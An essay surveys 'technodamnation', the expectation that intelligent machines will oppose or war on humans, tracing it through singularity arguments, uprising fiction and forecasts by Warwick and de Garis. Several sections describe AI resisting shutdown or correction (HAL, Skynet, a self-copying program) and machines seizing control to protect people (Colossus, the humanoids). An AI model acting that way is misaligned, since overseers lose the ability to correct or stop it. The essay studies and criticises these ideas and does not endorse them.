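# Technodamnation: the expectation that intelligent machines will wage war on humans

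## What Brooks meant by technodamnation

Technodamnation is the expectation that intelligent machines will be in conflict with humans and may wage war on them. The word comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who used it in passing in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Brooks was then a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and chief technical officer of iRobot, the company that makes the Roomba floor cleaner. The worry is older than computers. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces concern about self-reproducing and evolving machines back a century and a half.

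The article's thesis, according to the abstract, is that powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will not arrive in a sudden "big bang", because it is already evolving alongside us. Brooks's one-line summary on his website, in *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, is that we are all machines, and robots in particular. He mentions technodamnation in passing, as something that other people expected and he did not.

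Those other people were singularitarians, believers in the singularity, a supposed point after which machines improve themselves so fast that human affairs change beyond prediction. The June 2008 issue was a special report on the idea, and its editors were unsympathetic. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* was the introduction, in which the journalist Glenn Zorpette repeated the nickname "the rapture of the geeks" and complained about credulous coverage in the science press. *Singular Simplicity* (2008), by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, ran under a line that called the story of the singularity sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. Zorpette wrote that he had mostly looked for authors with no public position on the singularity, and Brooks was among those he invited.

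*The Singularity* (2008), Andy Ross's abridgement of the pieces by Zorpette, John Horgan, Brooks and others, covers the idea in three sentences. Brooks wrote that some singularitarians expect "a kind of techno-utopia" in which people download their consciousness into machines and live on after death without bodies. Others expect "a kind of techno-damnation", with intelligent machines "in conflict with humans, maybe waging war against us". He concluded, "Their arguments are plausible, but plausibility is by no means certainty."

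### AGI and the singularity

Both expectations start from artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Brooks thought AGI was possible because he saw people as machines too, made of billions of biomolecules that interact according to rules from physics and chemistry. If we learned the rules that govern our brains, we should in principle be able to reproduce them in silicon and steel, and he believed the result would have human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. The term AGI ordinarily means only an AI system with abilities about as broad as a human's, whether or not it feels anything.

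He also gave a more practical standard, by which a true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought building a machine with all four might take ten years or a hundred. In a later essay, Brooks still held that AGI was possible in principle, but much further off than many pundits claimed. A machine could meet his standard without being smarter than its makers or wanting anything from them, so building one would not by itself be a reason to expect war.

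The fear requires machines that go well beyond AGI, and the singularity is the usual account of how they would get there. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. If people build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, it will also surpass them at designing machines. It can then design a better machine than people can, that machine can design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. In IEEE Spectrum's version, each generation takes weeks or days where it once took years or decades. Brooks described the same loop as positive feedback, in which AGIs enhance themselves until they comprehend the universe far better than we do, and the world then changes in ways we cannot fathom.

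Whether self-improvement leads to an explosion depends largely on whether each redesign makes the next one quicker. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. If every redesign takes a year, progress is steady and there is no explosion. Good's argument does not establish which would happen. Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who was building computer memory modeled on the human neocortex, told the magazine that exponential growth requires exponential consumption of matter, energy and time, which always runs into limits. He expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, perhaps quite soon, but did not expect runaway improvement.

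Brooks wrote that the singularity "will be a period, not an event", in which machines grow gradually more intelligent from one generation to the next. He therefore used "singularity" more loosely than Chalmers, to cover the whole period of change, however slow. He strongly suspected that truly artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030.

The singularity need not involve a separate population of machines. Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist whose 1993 essay launched the modern movement, listed five scenarios in the same issue. People could create superhuman intelligence in computers, become superhuman themselves through better interfaces with computers, or do so through biomedical improvement of the brain. The superhuman being could also be humanity together with its networks and databases, or a worldwide web of embedded microprocessors. Technodamnation requires machines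 and humans to be separate parties, so it fits the first scenario, arguably fits the last, and makes little sense in the other three.

### The two expectations

The techno-utopia had an elaborate literature by 2008. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010), a study by a scholar of religion, describes its doctrine, drawing mainly on books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to this doctrine, human bodies limit what we can learn and fail after a few decades. Machine intelligence will soon surpass ours, and at about the same time we will understand the brain well enough to copy a mind into a machine. The copy would live on as software, at first in a robot body and later in virtual worlds. Moravec and Kurzweil count the copy as the same person because they locate identity in a pattern of neural activity, whatever body carries it. On their view,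 a close enough simulation could therefore even bring back the dead.

Every step here is open to dispute, and some people in the special report disputed them. The neurobiologist Steven Rose told Horgan that claims of imminent uploading were "pretty much crap". He rejected the premise that a psyche consists of algorithms that could run equally well on silicon, because the human psyche evolved in a social, emotional animal of flesh and blood.

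Geraci finds close parallels between this doctrine and ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, which predicts the imminent defeat of the forces that make people suffer, a purified new kingdom and glorified bodies for the saved. The phrase "rapture of the geeks" makes the same comparison jokingly. Given these parallels, "damnation" is the obvious word for the bad ending, but it is stronger than Brooks's description calls for. Damnation in the religious sense is final and usually deserved. Brooks described conflict, with war as a "maybe", and a conflict can end in a truce or a human victory.

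Brooks describes the pessimists in much less detail. In Ross's abridgement, he names Kurzweil when explaining how a superhuman AGI might come about, but he doesn't name anyone who expects war, or say what would cause it or how it would go. The "their" in "their arguments are plausible" could mean the pessimists alone or singularitarians of both kinds. Either way, he grants that the case for conflict is plausible, though he did not believe it.

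Brooks's verdict of plausibility is also a limited one. An argument is plausible when none of its steps looks obviously wrong, but the chance that all of them hold can still be quite low. Five independent steps that are each 80 percent likely, for example, all hold only about a third of the time. Brooks gave no number. His verdict is inconsistent with treating the war as a settled fact or dismissing the people who expect it as fools.

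Later writers kept the distinction between the two camps. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* contrasts optimists, who expect the singularity to bring abundance, with "doomers," who expect harm. But many people came to use "singularity" to mean the harmful outcome. First Things' *Singularity Watch*, a comment on the issue in which Brooks's article appeared, jokingly defined the singularity as the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and Skynet, the hostile computer system of the *Terminator* films, becomes self-aware. A 2015 article from NDU Press, the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, described it in earnest as machine intelligence far more advanced than ours and in direct competition with us. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that the term has become synonymous with the malevolent AIs of a fictional robot uprising, although most essayists who discuss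 the risks of superintelligence explicitly reject that scenario. Brooks, by contrast, uses "singularity" for a change in what machines can do and "technodamnation" for one opinion about what happens next.

### Harm, opposition and war

"Technodamnation" can cover several claims. Brooks's own wording contains two, that machines will oppose people and that machines and people will go to war. People speaking more loosely about dangerous machines often add a third, that machines will harm us, as if it were the same claim.

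Machines can do great harm without hostile aims, so the scale of a disaster does not show whether they were opposing humans. The article from NDU Press sets the "misguided" nuclear control system of the 1983 film *WarGames* beside the "malicious" robots of *Terminator*, and either could kill a great many people. A writer at Common Dreams, a news and opinion site, imagines AI systems that obliterate all human life while fighting one another, though none of them need have been hostile to humans.

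Opposition means that a machine pursues something and works against the people who stand in its way. Brooks later wrote in Robohub's *artificial intelligence is a tool not a threat* that being evil towards humans would require both an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behaviour. This seems right for evil, but opposition requires less. Suppose a system pursues a target that its makers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and also resists their attempts to correct it. It opposes them without malice and perhaps with only a crude grasp of what they want. It might not hurt anyone, either. A program that copies itself to another computer to avoid being shut down is working against its owners, but the only harm may be an afternoon of lost time.

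War requires a good deal more. It is organised force between two sides, sustained over time. The machines would need weapons, or control of somebody else's, and enough coordination to use them for a common purpose. People would need to be able to fight back, or it would be a massacre rather than a war. The two sides would also have to fight instead of reaching some settlement. Most opponents usually settle, because fighting harms everyone involved.

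A person can expect machines to overtake us without believing in technodamnation. John Casti, who built computer simulations of complex human systems, told the magazine that the singularity would end the supremacy of *Homo sapiens*, but he predicted that humans and machines "will go their separate ways".

In Brooks's sense, technodamnation is opposition to humans by machines that may lead to war, and harm by itself does not qualify. A war would involve both opposition and harm, but either can occur without a war, so war cannot be more likely than either and may be far less likely. Evidence for one of these is also often poor evidence for another. A fatal accident with an automated vehicle shows that machines can do harm, but it is almost no evidence about whether they will oppose us. A program that resists correction is evidence of opposition, but only weak evidence that machines will wage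 war. Similarly, even if the idea of a robot war is ridiculous, that is no reason to think that machines are safe.

### Social truth

A social truth is a claim that a society treats as true because people widely share and repeat it, whether or not the evidence supports it. The term is not Brooks's. A social truth can turn out to be correct, but repetition is not what makes it so. For example, generations of parents have made children wait an hour after lunch before swimming. Very few of them could have named a study that supported the rule. They had learned it from their own parents, and everybody else at the pool seemed to know it too.

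Expectations about machines can have the same kind of influence. Geraci argues that Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises of utopia deserve attention because they help shape public discussion of robotics, "whether or not they are plausible". There is no obvious reason why the expectation of war should work differently.

Zorpette's introduction addresses both whether the singularitarians are right and why they believe what they do, which are easy to confuse. He attacked their extrapolations and their grasp of neuroscience, which bears on whether their forecasts are any good. But he noted "most of all" that they predicted fabulous advances conveniently soon enough to save themselves from dying. He may be right about their motive, and it is a decent reason to look hard at their dates, but a forecast can come true even if the forecaster badly wanted it to. Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation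 for belief in technodamnation, since hardly anyone hopes for a war with machines.

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in the same issue that being able to visualise a future is no evidence that it is likely, or even possible. His examples were the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood. By the same reasoning, being able to picture a machine war easily is no reason to expect one, but this doesn't mean the war won't happen because it sounds like a film. Why people believe in technodamnation and whether they are correct are separate questions that need separate evidence.

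## The uprising story in fiction

Technodamnation in Brooks's sense is an expectation about the real world, but most people first encounter the idea in fiction. In the uprising story, machines made to serve people turn on them by force. Most versions follow the same steps. People build machines to do work they would rather not do themselves. The machines gain a will of their own or go beyond their orders. Something sets them against people, and they attack. People resist, and either win or lose.

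The first step does much to cause the second. A servant that can do everything we can do needs intellect and some independence, and a servant with both can imagine doing something else. In *The automaton chronicles*, a short history of imagined robots, Cave and Dihal (2018) trace this tension to a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". The story must also give the servant a motive, since a servant able to refuse orders may have no reason to do so.

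Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, finds a common pattern in the best-known uprising stories: a machine becomes self-aware, goes beyond the function its creators gave it, and rebels against them. This pattern doesn't explain why the machines rebel, and it leaves out the stories in which they never disobey. Usually the machines resent their servitude, want to prevent their own shutdown, or try much too hard to protect us. These motives make for quite different stories, and a reader who finds one of them silly has no reason yet to dismiss the others.

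### Butler's war on the machines

Ancient literature has intelligent machines but hardly any uprisings. In the *Iliad*, golden handmaidens faithfully help the smith god Hephaestus at his forge. The bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing rocks at invaders. In later legends, artificial beings go wrong more often. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (Barthelmess and Furbach, 2014) retells the best-known version of the Golem story, in which a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague makes a man of clay to protect the Jewish ghetto. The Golem does this well until the rabbi forgets to deactivate it on the Sabbath. It then becomes a monster, and he has to destroy it.

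Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) added a grievance to the uprising story. Her creature turns to murder because people reject him and his maker refuses to build him a companion. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on workshops with more than 150 experts, treats the novel as the model for later stories of creations that rise against us. But the creature is biological, and his quarrel is mostly with his maker rather than with humanity.

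The idea of a struggle between humanity and machines in general appears in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. Its author, Samuel Butler, was then a sheep farmer and later became a novelist. Applying Darwin's theory to machinery, he argued that people copy and improve useful machines, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He concluded that people were building their own successors, because machines were developing far faster than living things and people were steadily giving them the power to regulate themselves, which "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race".

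Butler expected the machines that succeeded us to be kind. They would have no jealousy, avarice or ambition, and they would treat people as we treat horses and dogs. They would also need people to feed and repair them and build more of them, so losing humanity would hurt them at least as badly as losing all our livestock would hurt us. He thought people would probably be better off under their rule. He still concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them" and that every machine should be destroyed. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, that only proved that our servitude had already begun.

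In the earliest version of the machine war, people start the fight, against machines that have only become useful. The machines in Butler's letter gain supremacy without an uprising, because every day more people spend their lives tending them. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant this, and he is at least partly joking when he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines". But his argument for striking first is a real one, and it requires only that people mind losing their supremacy, not that the machines be hostile.

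Butler reworked the letter as the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. The people of Erewhon have followed the advice in his letter. They destroyed every machine invented in the previous 300 years, according to an Ars Technica article reproduced in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*. The article adds that Butler may have inspired the name of the Butlerian Jihad, the ancient crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

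### Revolt against servitude

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) introduced both the uprising story in its full form and the word "robot", which derives from *robota*, meaning forced labour. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company whose island factory makes fifteen thousand artificial workers a day. The factory makes them from flesh rather than metal, mixing the flesh like dough and spinning their nerves in a mill.

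In the opening scene the director, Domin, explains the robots' design to a visitor, Helena Glory. He says that the best worker is the cheapest, which is the one with the fewest needs. The younger Rossum therefore left out everything a worker does not use, such as feeling happy and playing the violin. The robots can recite an encyclopedia but never think of anything new. Domin is about to have his typist, Sulla, cut open to prove that she is a robot. Helena protests, but Sulla does not mind. She does not understand dying and knows only that she would "cease to move".

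Robots like these have no reason to revolt, so Čapek supplies one through Helena's kindness. Seton Hill University's *RUR* recounts that she wants to help the robots and persuades a scientist to modify some of them so that their souls can develop more fully. Meanwhile, people all over the world have stopped having children, since robots do all the work and humans are no longer needed. One of the modified robots then issues a manifesto calling on the robots of the world to exterminate the human race.

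The directors, besieged in the factory, hope to trade old Rossum's manuscript, the only instructions for making robots, for their lives. But Helena has burned it. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, the head of construction, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They then discover that they cannot reproduce, so they too will soon die out. Only the last scene, in which two robots fall in love, offers any hope of avoiding extinction.

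Čapek puts a good deal of the blame on the people in the play, not just the technology. In a late exchange reproduced by Blackbird (2022), a literary journal, Domin insists that he wanted to free humanity from degrading work. Alquist answers that the shareholders dream only of dividends, "and their dividends are the ruin of mankind". Goode places the play in the industrial politics of its time, when the oppression of workers was under debate. Many critics read stories of robot revolt as parables of slavery or class. In that reading, the robots have a fair grievance and the audience should partly side with them.

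Later stories with this motive also work as drama because any person in the machines' position would want revenge. In *Blade Runner* (1982), the artificial "replicants" are slave labourers who live for four years, and their leader wants more time. In the television series *Westworld* (2016–2022), the robots are hosts in a theme park where guests pay to shoot and rape them.

This motive is the weakest guide to real machines, though. It relies on the machine resenting its work as a human slave would, and *R.U.R.* shows that such resentment does not follow from intelligence or from being given orders. Sulla speaks four languages and takes orders without resenting anything. The robots revolt only after somebody alters them to be more like people. A designer who never made that change, deliberately or by accident, would have no reason to fear an uprising with this motive.

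### Asimov's laws and protective tyrants

By the 1940s the plot was a cliché. Isaac Asimov, the American author of many robot stories, complained in a 1964 introduction about endless tales in which a robot destroys its maker. He called the underlying fear the "Frankenstein complex". He responded with the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in the story "Runaround" (1942) and built into his fictional robots. Barthelmess and Furbach reproduce them. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

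The ranking of the Laws is mostly what prevents an uprising, because a robot that must obey cannot revolt against servitude, and one that puts its own survival last cannot fight off the people who come to switch it off. Barthelmess and Furbach object that the Laws still imply that robots are dangerous in general, since otherwise nobody would need them. Asimov compared the Laws with ordinary safety features such as the hilt of a knife, and a knife can need a hilt without having any intent to cut us.

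But the First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to prevent harm wherever it can. People often come to harm through their own choices, so a robot could obey the law by overriding them. Asimov recognized this problem in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), whose heroine thinks it is wonderful that the computers managing the world economy quietly ruin the careers of people who oppose them. The computers do this because humanity would be worse off without them.

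Jack Williamson portrayed protection by robots as horrible in "With Folded Hands" (1947). Sleek black robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town, offering free service under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They take over driving and cooking because both are dangerous, and they will not let a man shave himself. They forbid hobbies with sharp tools and anything else that might hurt someone. They also consider unhappiness harmful, so they treat people who remain unhappy with drugs or brain surgery.

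The humanoids' inventor, an old man named Sledge, built them after a terrible war to stop people from ever fighting another. He tries to destroy the distant machine that controls them and fails. The humanoids operate on his brain, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of inventing anything. The story's main character is left sitting with his hands folded, because there is nothing else he may safely do.

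The machines in the story all obey, and none bears anybody ill will. There is no war, because the humanoids win before people understand there is anything to fight about. The story therefore fits technodamnation poorly, but it is perhaps the most frightening of these works, since the problem lies in an instruction that sounds entirely reasonable.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) gave a similar protector nuclear weapons. The United States hands control of its missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain to prevent tampering, hoping that a machine without fear or anger will keep the peace. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. The machines then merge and take control of the world. Colossus abolishes war, as its makers wanted, but does so by threatening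 to kill millions of people whenever they disobey. In the 1970 film, it predicts that its creator, Charles Forbin, will come to love it, and he replies that he never will.

Machines in more recent films still rebel in order to protect people. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer decides that the Three Laws require it to take away people's freedom for their own safety. In *Eagle Eye* (2008), a military computer tries to kill most of the American government because it judges that the government has betrayed the people. *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Tlili, 2025) describes both as films about protectors whose goal becomes human extinction, but neither machine has that goal. The mistake is understandable, because people have come to expect extermination in films about rebellious computers.

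### Self-defence

The third common motive is to finish a task. People are about to switch the machine off, and it stops them. This requires neither resentment nor excessive devotion.

HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), reports a fault in an antenna unit. The two astronauts on duty can find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod where they think HAL cannot hear them and agree to disconnect it if it has made a mistake, but HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills one of them outside the ship, cuts off life support to three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back in, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman forces his way in through an airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece while it pleads with him. HAL's opposition is lethal,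 but the conflict is between one machine and five people, so it is not a war.

In *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a computer network built to run American defences, came to see all people as a threat and started a nuclear war to exterminate them. In the sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to shut it down, in effect following Butler's advice. Skynet responded by firing American missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack would kill its enemies at home. Goode therefore describes its aim as self-preservation.

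*The Matrix* (1999) leaves open who started the war between humans and machines. The machines have won and keep people in pods as a source of power, their minds occupied by a simulated world. The rebel leader Morpheus does not know which side struck first, only that people darkened the sky to cut the machines off from the sun.

Self-defence requires fewer assumptions about the machine's psychology than any other motive. It could apply to any system that pursues a goal and can work out that being turned off would prevent it from reaching that goal. But the machine also needs a lot of power to act on this motive. HAL controls the doors and the air, and Skynet controls the missiles. In both cases people handed over those powers before they knew how the machine would react to losing them.

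### Recent versions

Films still use the uprising plot now that people talk to machines every day, though film-makers have started to vary it. In Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023), America is fighting a war to wipe out AI, which it blames for a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles. A character on the other side says that human error caused the explosion. If he is right, the war comes from belief in an uprising that never happened.

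*The Electric State* (2025) returns to the theme of servitude. Its robots rebel for rights in the 1990s, lose the war, and sign a peace treaty, with the advertising mascot Mr. Peanut as their representative. Few machine wars on screen end in a negotiated settlement. In the more traditional *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), a rogue AI seizes one country's nuclear arsenal after another. In *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future recruits diner customers to stop a rogue AI before it takes over. The premise is close to that of *The Terminator*, but the film is more comedic.

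### An enemy that can be fought

These machines are surprisingly easy to beat. Skynet has killed most of humanity and commands factories, aircraft and an army of robots, yet it is losing to people who live in tunnels. Its main plan is to send one robot back in time to kill a waitress. The machines of *The Matrix* could do without people, since a human body uses more energy than it gives back, but the film keeps people alive because its story is about them.

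The Royal Society report offers some reasons for this. Film and television need bodies on screen, and stories generally favour human actors in human dramas, so the simplest way to include a machine is to give it human form. An actor can then play it, and the audience can read its feelings. It's also much easier to show a hero fighting a robot than correcting a machine's faulty objective.

A machine can work as a villain without a body, as HAL does with only a red light and a calm voice. A plot is easier to build around an opponent that wants something, because the hero can guess what it will do next and try to prevent it. The fight also has to be close. If the machines are too weak, the story ends quickly, and if they are far cleverer than people, it ends even sooner. Fiction therefore favours machines that can threaten everyone but make careless mistakes that let someone defeat them.

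The uprising story seems to draw on a broader fear of losing control. An analysis of a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles, cited in the Royal Society report, identified control and its loss as a recurring motif in films about AI. In a 1981 passage reproduced by Aberystwyth University, Asimov wrote that as human control decreases, "the machine becomes frightening in exact proportion". The uprising story turns the loss of control into a contest, in which the machine takes control and the hero might take it back.

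Written fiction can do without a fight between humans and machines more easily than film can. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes people who depend on a vast machine for everything and come to worship it. They die when it breaks down, though neither side has attacked the other. "With Folded Hands" has no real fight either. But far more people know *The Terminator*, and its kind of machine is the one they picture.

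This limits how far fiction can help people judge the danger. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an essay in a journal of science fiction research, argues that stories let the public reason about frightening scenarios. People can then dismiss unfounded fears and give a fair hearing to fears that sound far-fetched. This is a good defence of the genre, but it works best for dangers that make good stories, and fewer stories are about people slowly becoming dependent on machines than about armed robots.

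### Uprising among the other hopes and fears

In 2019, Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction to map English-language Western ideas about AI. They sorted these ideas into four hopes, each paired with a fear. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, explains the pairs. The hope of immortality is paired with the fear of inhumanity, because people who extend their lives may lose their identity in the process. A life of ease may bring obsolescence, as people who no longer have to work find that nobody needs them. Gratification may bring alienation if machines become better company than other people. The fourth hope is dominance, in which AI protects what its owners have and gives them power over others. It is paired with the fear of uprising, because the AI could use that power against its owners.

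Uprising is thus one of the scheme's four fears. The scheme does not show how many of the works are about uprising, and *The automaton chronicles* calls rebellion the most potent of all our fears about AI. Some uprisings come from a wish for dominance, as with Skynet and Colossus, which both began as weapons systems. But the shareholders of *R.U.R.* wanted cheap labour, and Williamson's townspeople wanted somebody else to do the housework. Under the scheme, these are stories about ease leading to obsolescence. The robots of *R.U.R.* make humans obsolete by massacring them, while Williamson's machines do so by serving them well.

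*Scary Robots* also gives some idea of how well people know the story. In an online survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, 44 percent recognised uprising from the media or conversation, compared with 55 percent for obsolescence and 53 percent for ease. But the survey represented uprising with the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which people could easily have heard without hearing about a revolt.

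### Friendly machines and Japan

Fiction also has many machines that are friendly to humans. Cave and Dihal contrast rebellious machines with C-3PO of *Star Wars* and the android child of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* (2001), and Goode adds Wall-E and the android Data from *Star Trek*. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), human colonists on the Moon revolt, and the computer is on their side. Benevolent machines called Minds run the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, and most of its citizens live happily. Even *Terminator 2* has a Terminator who protects the hero. Other machines lose interest in humans. The AI companion in *Her* (2013) outgrows the man who loves her and leaves with others of her kind.

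Japan is the usual example of a country that tells the story differently. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announces the Society's report, contrasts the hyper-aggressive Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat, and says that Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. The best-known friendly machine is Astro Boy, a heroic robot child created by the artist Osamu Tezuka in the early 1950s. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, an essay by a Japanese writer, notes that the city of Niiza has registered him as a resident.

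Barthelmess and Furbach collect several explanations. The Abrahamic religions punish people who try to be like God, and making a living being is a clear example. Shinto attributes a spiritual essence even to inanimate things, so a robot is less of an intrusion. The Japanese robot pioneer Makoto Nishimura wrote in 1928 that if humans are the children of nature, artificial humans are its grandchildren. Industrial history may matter too. English workers smashed weaving machines in the early nineteenth century because industrialisation had made their lives worse, whereas in Japan after the Second World War, industrialisation came with rapidly rising living standards.

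The explanations are plausible, but the difference they are meant to explain is less clear than it looks. Many of Japan's famous robots could not rebel, because people control them. Krebs (2006), in *On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots*, points out that the giant robots of Japanese comics are usually remote-controlled, and cites a 1981 survey that put 73 percent of works in that category. A story about a boy who pilots a giant robot is very little evidence of whether its readers would trust a machine that made its own decisions. Japanese artists have also told the uprising story. Tezuka put a robot revolt into his comic *Metropolis* in 1949, before he created Astro Boy, and a Tokyo theatre had staged *R.U.R.* as early as 1924.

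The contrast is even weaker in people's attitudes than in stories. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, compared academic staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff reported many more experiences with robots. But on implicit measures, which infer people's associations without asking for their opinions, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots. Barthelmess and Furbach, who favour the cultural explanation, suggest that highly educated staff may have been the wrong people to test. That is possible, but in surveys using a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots, Japanese respondents were not significantly more positive than Dutch or American ones, and on some scales they were more negative.

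Friendly robots seem more prominent in Japanese popular culture, and rebellious ones in English-language film, but that doesn't mean fear of machines is specifically Western. The Japanese staff in MacDorman's study had known Astro Boy and Doraemon for decades and still felt warmer towards people than towards robots.

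## Forecasts of a machine war and the arguments against them

Despite the fame of *The Terminator*, only a few people have actually forecast a machine war, and they disagree about who would fight whom. Many of their critics also think advanced AI could be a disaster, and object only to the idea that the disaster would be a war. Brooks is unusual in rejecting both ideas.

### Warwick's argument from dominance

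Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was fairly cautious at first. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, reported a talk in which Warwick said that machines could begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. He thought it would be crazy to rule this out. He was much more certain eighteen months later, when he published the book *March of the Machines*. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, told readers to be ready for a life of slavery, with "human farms and maybe even human pets". The article contains no new evidence to explain the change.

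He argues that humans dominate the earth because we are more intelligent than other animals, since many of them are stronger or faster than us. He predicts that machines will become more intelligent than us and will therefore dominate us in turn. He says we can't rely on them to be kind, because we are not kind to less intelligent animals.

The weak step in the argument is from intelligence to dominance, and Warwick provides a good counterexample. He imagines a superhuman born with a thousand times normal brain power, and reckons that the rest of us could end the threat by dropping this person into the Thames in concrete boots. If so, a thousandfold advantage in intelligence is worth very little to someone who is alone and physically vulnerable. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review of the book's revised edition, found that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power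 to dominate. The conclusion that intelligent machines will dominate is then true by definition, but a machine that beats everyone at chess may have no intelligence of this kind.

Warwick sometimes supplied the missing premise. In *Kevin Warwick*, an interview with Christopher, he said that something "more intelligent and more powerful" than us would most likely be in control. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't explain how machines would get the power. Warwick thought we would hand it over. He described a defence network that launches missiles without waiting for a human decision. An intelligent network might decide to fire first, particularly if the enemy had one too, and neither side could switch off its own without leaving itself exposed.

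This is the most convincing part of the article, and it requires no malice from the machines. But it describes a war between two human states in which machines have replaced the generals, and it doesn't follow that machines would farm humans. People keep animals mostly for food and labour, and a machine that outdid us at everything would have little use for either. According to Andrew, the book also suggests that machines might hunt people for sport or stage gladiatorial combats, for which they would need a taste for violent entertainment.

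Andrew's other objection is that Warwick compares machines with unaided human brains, whereas the real contest would be between a breakaway faction of machines and humans working with loyal ones. That makes a takeover look less likely. But the loyal machines might not stay loyal. If they were copies of the rebels, they would presumably have the same reasons to defect. Andrew's point is therefore strong only if people use many different kinds of machine rather than the same system.

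### De Garis's war between humans

Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a paper that summarises his 2005 book of the same name, forecast a war late this century that would kill billions of people. The war would be between people who want to build godlike machines, whom he called "Cosmists", and people who want to stop them, whom he called "Terrans". A third group, the "Cyborgs", hope to become godlike by adding components to their own brains. De Garis was building an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China at the time.

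De Garis calls the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He estimated that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second, by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 10 signals a second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected computer chips to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, which they did not. The calculation also covers only raw speed, and he conceded that neuroscience would first have to discover how to turn speed into intelligence.

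The war does not depend on these numbers. As household robots get cleverer every year, people begin to ask whether there should be a limit, and political parties form around the question. Eventually someone starts assassinating the heads of companies and burning robot factories. The Terrans fear that artilects may come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. They also know that once artilects exist it will be too late to stop them, so they must strike while they can still win. They would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. The Cosmists anticipate this reasoning and arm themselves in advance.

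This is Butler's call for war on the machines, redirected at the people who make them. The urge to attack before it is too late is a real motive, and states have started wars because of it. The Terrans could have this motive even if artilects were not dangerous, as long as they thought artilects might be.

De Garis's war scenario requires the Terrans to have no better option than killing people, but they could try to negotiate a ban. Formal models of war can be used to study whether rivals in such a position fight or settle. The two camps would also have to be separate enough to fight. De Garis expected brain-building to become the world's largest industry, with defence ministries among its keenest supporters, so the Terrans would be taking on their own economy and army. In his scenario, they overcome this by seizing a world government, which he thought likely to exist by the middle of the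 century.

De Garis bases his claim that people would care enough to fight on a vote he held after his talks. He asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they usually split between 50/50 and 60/40. He concluded that such an even division would make the war more bitter. But he also noticed that most people, himself included, were highly ambivalent. Ambivalent people would also split fairly evenly in a vote, but they are unlikely to fight a war over the question.

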